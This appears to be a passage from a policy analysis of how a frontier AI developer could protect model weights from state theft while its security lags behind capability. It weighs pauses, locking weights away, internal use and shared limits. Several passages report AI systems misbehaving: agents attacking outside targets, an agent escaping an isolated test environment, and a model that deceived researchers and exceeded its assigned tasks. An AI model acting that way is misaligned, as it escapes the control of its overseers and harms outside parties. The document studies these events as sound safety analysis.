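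A deliberate slowdown could push the date back. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow capability improvements so that safety measures could catch up. But METR's findings cover the weeks before and after the call, and competitors have not agreed to slow down, so planning around a slowdown would be risky.

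### Whether designs will become obsolete

One reason to wait is that an early design may be wrong by the time the developer needs it. New accelerators may need more power and cooling than the hall can supply, or the final SL5 standard may require a different layout. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm.

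This is a good argument against ordering thousands of accelerators today, but a much weaker one against buying land or reserving transformers, which hardly depend on the details of the next chip. The developer can therefore commit in stages, buying the most durable things first. It can also design the hall with spare power, cooling and floor strength, which costs more at the start but makes a later redesign less likely.

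Waiting also doesn't remove the risk of obsolescence. If rack designs change every year, a hall designed in 2028 can become outdated just like one designed in 2027. Delay is useful mainly when a particular question will be resolved by a known date, and a general hope that designs will improve is a poor reason to wait. For instance, a developer about to choose between one large site and several small ones could benefit from waiting three months for a decision on whether Weight Enclaves may be linked.

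Better tools could also shorten the project, but the developer would finish sooner by waiting for them only if each month of waiting saved more than a month of work. AI is unlikely to save that much, since construction takes 18 of the project's 39 months.

### Whether the forecasts are wrong

Forecasts of AI progress change a lot. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes how the estimated doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half once the trend covered newer models. If a dangerous capability needed six more doublings, that revision would move its expected arrival from 42 months away to about 21. The post warns that the faster trend could be an artefact of the coding tasks METR uses.

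Recent forecasts have also erred by underestimating AI progress, which hurts developers that start late. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, below METR's central estimate of about two. Forecasts could overestimate progress too. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

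A planner can test how much such errors matter by stretching or compressing the illustrative curve. Each cell of the table gives the chance of being late and the expected months of exposure.

| Forecast | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every date twice as close | At least 75%, at least 17.8 months | At least 75%, at least 26.8 months |
| Original curve | 53%, 8.7 months | 66%, 15.9 months |
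| Every date twice as far away | 19%, 3.4 months | 28%, 6.2 months |

With the slow forecast, starting now is better than waiting a year only if a month of exposure is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a month of being early. A developer that thinks theft would do modest damage could therefore reasonably wait. But if a month of exposure is nine times as bad, the best time to finish is month 24, which is 15 months before the project could be ready. Waiting would then be justified only if the forecast were wrong by much more than a factor of two.

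Waiting for clearer evidence may not help much either, because the evidence could be less clear by the time the upgrades are needed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automated research are also getting harder to measure.

### Whether stolen weights lose their value

The most serious argument for waiting is that stolen weights may soon be worth little. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If anyone can download an equally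 good model a few months later, a state that spends years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a theft gains only a short lead.

This argument has some force when the danger is misuse by large numbers of people. If an open model will give them the same abilities in six months, a leak only brings the harm forward by six months. Those months can still matter, because defenders could use them to fix the software flaws that the model can find.

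The argument is weaker for a state that wants to automate its own research. Raschka measured the gap to models the public can use, but developers also have stronger unreleased ones. A spy inside a developer's network would probably take one of those, which might give the state a lead much longer than three months. A lead is also worth more when progress is fast. If AI doubles the pace, six months bring as much progress as a year did before.

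A protection gap also exposes later models, because a thief who remains undetected can copy each one as it appears. The ageing of the first stolen copy therefore does little to reduce the harm from continued exposure. Open models could also fall further behind if their developers stop publishing their best work for commercial or security reasons. A building started in 2027 has to protect the models of 2030, and their value to a thief is hard to predict from open models' current three-month lag.

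Even a large fall in the value of stolen weights has a limited effect on the start date. In the original example, where exposure costs nine times as much as being early, the best finish is month 12. If stolen weights lose half their value, *h* falls to 4.5*c* and the best finish moves to about month 18 or 19. Month 39, the earliest the project can finish, becomes the best date only if the value falls by about 90%.

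## What can be done when capability arrives first

A developer inside the protection gap can't speed up the slow upgrades much, but it can change what it does with the model in the meantime. It has seven main options, which it can combine. The table gives rough times for a developer that has made no special preparations.

| Option | Time to take effect | Attackers it hinders most | What stays exposed |
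|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training or further scaling | Days | All of them, but only for models that don't exist yet | Existing models and algorithmic insights |
| Finish training, then lock the weights away | Days to weeks | Remote hackers and most insiders | The weights during training, and algorithmic insights |
| Use the model only inside the company | Days | Outsiders who misuse or imitate the model by questioning it | The weights |
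| Release it to selected defenders | Weeks, then months of repairs | Hackers who rely on flaws that the defenders fix | The weights and the defenders' accounts |
| Move it to a small hardened site | Weeks if the site exists, years if not | Remote hackers and intruders | Earlier copies, and the people who work at the site |
| Cut copies and access | Days to a few months | Insiders, and hackers with stolen logins | The remaining copies and people |
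| Continue and prepare for theft | Weeks to months | None directly, but thieves can do less harm | The weights |

### Pausing training

A pause shortens the protection gap by delaying the capability, if the security work continues. Engineers can stop a training run within hours, but the half-trained model still exists. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights so far, and a thief with enough computers could continue the training from one. If a run saves a checkpoint every day and keeps them all, a pause after 60 days leaves 60 copies to protect, so the developer should delete most of them.

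The accelerators can do other work during a pause, so the main disadvantage is falling behind competitors. OpenAI has accepted this at least twice. Its August 2026 pause over Astra included its largest planned frontier run, according to SmarterX. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which a group of its AI agents attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused again in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. Both pauses were mainly about controlling models rather than stopping spies.

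In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to better protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff off frontier work.

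Six weeks is enough time to delete spare copies, remove unnecessary access and tighten network rules, but far too little to raise a company from around SL3 to SL4. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei has said the delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. That condition is more useful than a fixed date, though only Anthropic decides whether the condition has been met.

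### Locking the weights away

A developer can put a finished model in storage by encrypting the weights, copying them to drives with no network connection, deleting every other copy and splitting the key among several people. If any three of five keyholders can rebuild the key, the model is still recoverable after one share is lost, and a spy has to recruit three people. Encrypting a terabyte at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, but finding all the other copies takes much longer.

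Locking the weights is probably the strongest quick protection for a finished model, but it comes only after training. If training takes three months and a thief has a 3% chance of getting in each month, the chance of a theft before the developer locks anything is about 9%. Locking the weights also doesn't protect the methods used to train them, which remain in the code and in researchers' heads.

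The developer pays for the whole training run and earns nothing from it while the model is in storage. It also can't study the model during that time, so it may not know whether storing it was necessary. It could test the model on a few isolated machines first, but that would leave the model exposed for a few more weeks. The developer may also be tempted to take the model out of storage early, because it is worth most in its first months, before competitors catch up.

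OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 resembles this option but had a different purpose. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a nearly finished product, but it provides no evidence about theft, because cancelling a launch leaves the weights on the company's servers.

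### Keeping the model inside the company

Mills (2026) reports for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to Axios. Some insiders would offer outsiders only limited products, such as tools for science or mathematics, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They are mostly concerned about controlling the models.

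Restricting a model to internal use protects its weights much less than it seems to. Customers of a released model only send text to a server and get text back, so withdrawing the service removes access that most thieves don't need. Nevo reproduces RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights, and by a rough count only three rely mainly on querying the model. Stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and flaws in server software work just as well against an unreleased model.

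Employees also have deeper access than customers. Researchers may retrain a model, examine its internal workings or connect it to company systems, and each activity gives an attacker more to exploit. If the model speeds up research, the company's other secrets become more valuable.

Keeping a model internal still has some benefits, because the model can run in fewer data centres and competitors can't train an imitation on its answers. The developer can also limit internal use. Johnson reports that Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and that it will experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train later ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson was talking about safety in general, but the point applies at least as well to theft.

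### Releasing it to selected defenders

A developer can let trusted organisations use a dangerous model before anyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The developer keeps the weights and can close the account of an organisation that misuses the model.

If a model can find software flaws before its developer can protect the weights, defenders can try to fix those flaws before attackers find them. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and defenders fix 100 a month. If a thief takes the weights after six months, 400 flaws remain. A fix protects only the systems where it is installed, and publishing it also shows attackers where to look in systems that nobody has updated.

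Unlike a pause or a lock, this option still helps after a theft. It works best against cyberattacks. There is no equivalent defense against a model that helps people make biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

Restricted release costs the developer some sales and gives the chosen partners an advantage over companies left out. It also helps only for a limited time. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan argues that frontier cyber capability won't stay with a few American developers for long, because techniques spread and competitors catch up. The developer therefore has to choose partners whose software protects many other people, and help them work quickly.

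### Fewer copies and a smaller site

Reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them is usually the best first step, since it takes few resources and makes several of the other options easier. Suppose 500 employees can copy the weights and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10%. If only 20 people have access, it falls to 0.4%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a foreign state would concentrate on recruiting those 20.

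For Astra, OpenAI also added stronger encryption, extra protection for the weights and more monitoring. Such measures hinder ordinary hackers and careless or disloyal staff, but a state that can exploit software flaws unknown to defenders may be able to get round them.

A developer can go further by moving the model to an improvised secure room. A one-terabyte model would probably fit in the memory of a single modern rack, so the developer could wall off part of an existing data centre, post guards and disconnect the room from outside networks. Staff would carry questions in and answers out on inspected drives. The room would lack the shielding and tamper protection that SL5 requires, and it could serve only a few users. It would still stop attacks that depend on a network connection.

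A government facility could offer much better protection. Nevo's proposed pilot sites would accept models that turn out to be dangerous after training, but the sites must be built first. Staffing could also cause delays. A courier can deliver the weights in a day, but a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, so the developer's engineers couldn't work on the model there unless they already had clearances.

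The developer would also lose some control over the model. Government officials might restrict the developer's access or use the model in ways the developer opposes. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post that favours a public-private partnership, acknowledges that government involvement has its own risks. The developer and the government should agree on who may use a model, and for what, before an emergency gives one of them all the bargaining power.

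### Preparing for theft

The last option is to keep working and plan for a possible theft. The developer watches for unusual copying, rehearses its response and decides in advance whom to warn. Fast detection can stop the thief from returning for the next model, though it can't bring back the stolen one. The developer can also tell the government what the model can do, so that agencies know which attacks to expect.

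Much of the preparation has to happen outside frontier AI developers. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) describes an August letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. They urged all organisations to fix their worst weaknesses, and said that AI companies should give defenders access to their most capable models during major incidents. The plan is reasonable, but the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines.

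AI makes some of this work easier. In *The Defender’s Window*, Brockman describes using an existing OpenAI model to find and repair weak security settings on a personal website. Small organisations without security staff could benefit most from tools like this. But a water company also has to test a repair before installing it on equipment that can't stop running, and that testing may still take months.

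Preparation is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a model, and it is worth doing alongside every other option. Preparation alone is suitable when defenders can counter a model's misuse. It is a poor response to a model that could help a state automate AI research, since improving hospital computers wouldn't remove the advantage the state would gain.

### Whether to stop alone

Anthropic argues against a developer pausing alone because less careful competitors would then set the pace of development. A thief could also steal an equivalent model from one of those competitors a few months later. But if a developer continues without adequate protection, a foreign state may steal its model even sooner.

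Amodei thinks a complete stop is "infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases this on the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, and the belief that safe development is possible. Amodei instead wants slower progress, and hopes it could bring an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Two years would be enough to close much of the gap for a building or vetting program that a developer had already started.

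A passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives a sense of what a delay costs. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A pause of *p* months uses up *p* months of that lead. If a theft would wipe out a lead of *ℓ* months, and the pause lowers the chance of theft by *d*, the pause preserves more of the lead on average when

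*d* × *ℓ* > *p*.

For a developer that cares only about staying ahead of a rival state and has a nine-month lead, a six-week pause must lower the chance of theft by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. Quick upgrades could do that only if theft was already fairly likely. A pause of nine months or more can't be worthwhile, because it uses up the whole lead. Such a developer therefore has a reason to improve security while it keeps training, and to pause only when training gets in the way of the improvements.

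A pause is also more attractive because a theft could let criminals misuse the model, and because pausing gives researchers time to find out whether they can control the next one. But a thief needs a great many accelerators to exploit a stolen model fully, so a theft may not wipe out the entire lead, which weakens the case for a pause.

Amodei also argues that one company's example puts pressure on others, because job candidates and customers prefer responsible companies. This seems plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, but less so for a pause that could make a company lose its position. The evidence so far is limited to short delays, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted. Those delays make it hard to argue that competition rules out every pause, but neither company has stopped for anything close to the years that SL5 would take.

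Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that applies to everyone tends to preserve the leader's position, which is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set and check the rules. It doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

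### Shared limits

A company that waits does not fall behind its competitors if they all have to wait too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

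They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*).

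A model that always gives the correct word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A perfect predictor scores 1. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and works for very different models. However, later training on practical tasks can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that make a model worth stealing.

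Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal also ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. A developer could therefore pass it with excellent monitoring but weak protection against spies.

Attaching a required security level to each limit would fix this. For example, developers could agree that no company trains a model beyond a certain capability until that company reaches SL4. Each company could pass the limit once its own protections were ready. Early security work now mostly costs a company money, but under this rule a company that started two years early would get ahead of its competitors.

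Amodei has proposed legislation that would block developers from training or deploying models beyond certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei also discusses limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research instead. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the first approach because it rewards companies for building safer technology, and suggests that Congress let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is necessary. A law would also settle a legal difficulty, since competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition rules.

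### Government help and international agreement

Some government help could arrive before the security upgrades are finished because it requires no construction. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military hackers test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insider logins that commercial testers can't match. Developers would have to fix critical findings quickly. Nevo also wants intelligence agencies to warn companies about specific plots, which could help developers decide when to lock a model away and when it is safe to use.

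US rules don't bind Chinese developers, so a long pause would probably need an international agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check whether others were complying. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Most other methods would need years of research first.

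One of the more promising methods limits the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. These chips could run models that answer users' questions but couldn't take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. Limits on outgoing data also make weights harder to steal, so the same equipment could both restrict training and improve security.

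Inspections conflict with security, though, because a site built to keep out foreign intelligence services would have to admit inspectors from the country its operators worry about most. Counting chips from outside the racks reveals fairly little sensitive information, while checking what the chips are doing could expose the weights or the training methods. Governments would need to design the inspection areas along with the building, which is one more reason to think about an agreement early.

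Strong security can also reduce the need for an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved the US lead, domestic rules might be enough for a while. Nobody has that protection now. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might prevent a misunderstanding but wouldn't slow AI development.

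### Whether any system can keep a state out

These plans all assume that better security will eventually work. Some of RAND's experts doubted that anything could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Their case is strongest for a model in use, because people and machines must keep accessing the weights, and each connection is a possible way in. A well-funded intelligence service can also wait for years, place an employee or tamper with a supplier, and it needs to succeed only once.

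Sceptics also doubt that companies will follow the written standards. Complete isolation and trustworthy suppliers are expensive and inconvenient, so an organisation told that it needs them may adopt a weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent. There is some precedent among defence contractors, who for years gave themselves better security scores than they deserved.

Security doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If a state has a 5% chance of stealing a model each month, a theft becomes more likely than not after about 14 months. If better security lowers the monthly chance to 1%, that takes almost six years. Making theft harder also reduces the number of attempts. Even a leading state reserves its top-priority operations for a few targets, so a developer that is safe from ordinary operations has far fewer attacks to worry about.

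On balance, the reply seems convincing as a reason to invest in security, but it doesn't justify calling any system state-proof. That label might lead a company to train a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous to create, so even a developer at SL5 should keep preparing for theft.

### A 12-month gap

Suppose a developer has just finished a dangerous model and its protection will be ready in 12 months. The following figures are all illustrative.

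If the developer continues as normal and prepares for theft, the chance of theft is 3% a month. If it restricts the model to internal use with few copies, it loses $300 million a month. The monthly chance of theft stays at 3% for the first three months, while staff find copies and remove access, and then falls to 1%. If it locks the weights away, it loses $1 billion a month and the monthly chance of theft falls to 0.1% immediately. The last column assumes that a competitor has an equally dangerous model after six months and takes no special precautions.

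| Option | Cost over 12 months | Chance of theft from the developer | Chance of theft from either company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and prepare | Little | 31% | 42% |
| Restricted internal use | $3.6 billion | 17% | 31% |
| Lock the weights away | $12 billion | 1% | 18% |

If the developer considers only its own model, it should continue when a theft would do less than about $26 billion in damage. Restricting use is cheapest when the damage would be between $26 billion and $54 billion, and locking the weights away is cheapest above that.

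Combining a lock with restricted use works better over most of this range. The developer could lock the weights away for the first three months, while staff put the restrictions in place, and then begin restricted use. This costs $5.7 billion and leaves a 9% chance of theft, and it is the cheapest choice when a theft would do between about $27 billion and $82 billion in damage. The short lock is worth its cost because it protects the weights until the ordinary restrictions are working.

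The competitor affects the result more than any of these refinements does. Even if the developer locks its model away for the whole year, there is an 18% chance that somebody steals an equivalent one. If a shared limit made the competitor lock its model away too, that chance would fall to about 2%.
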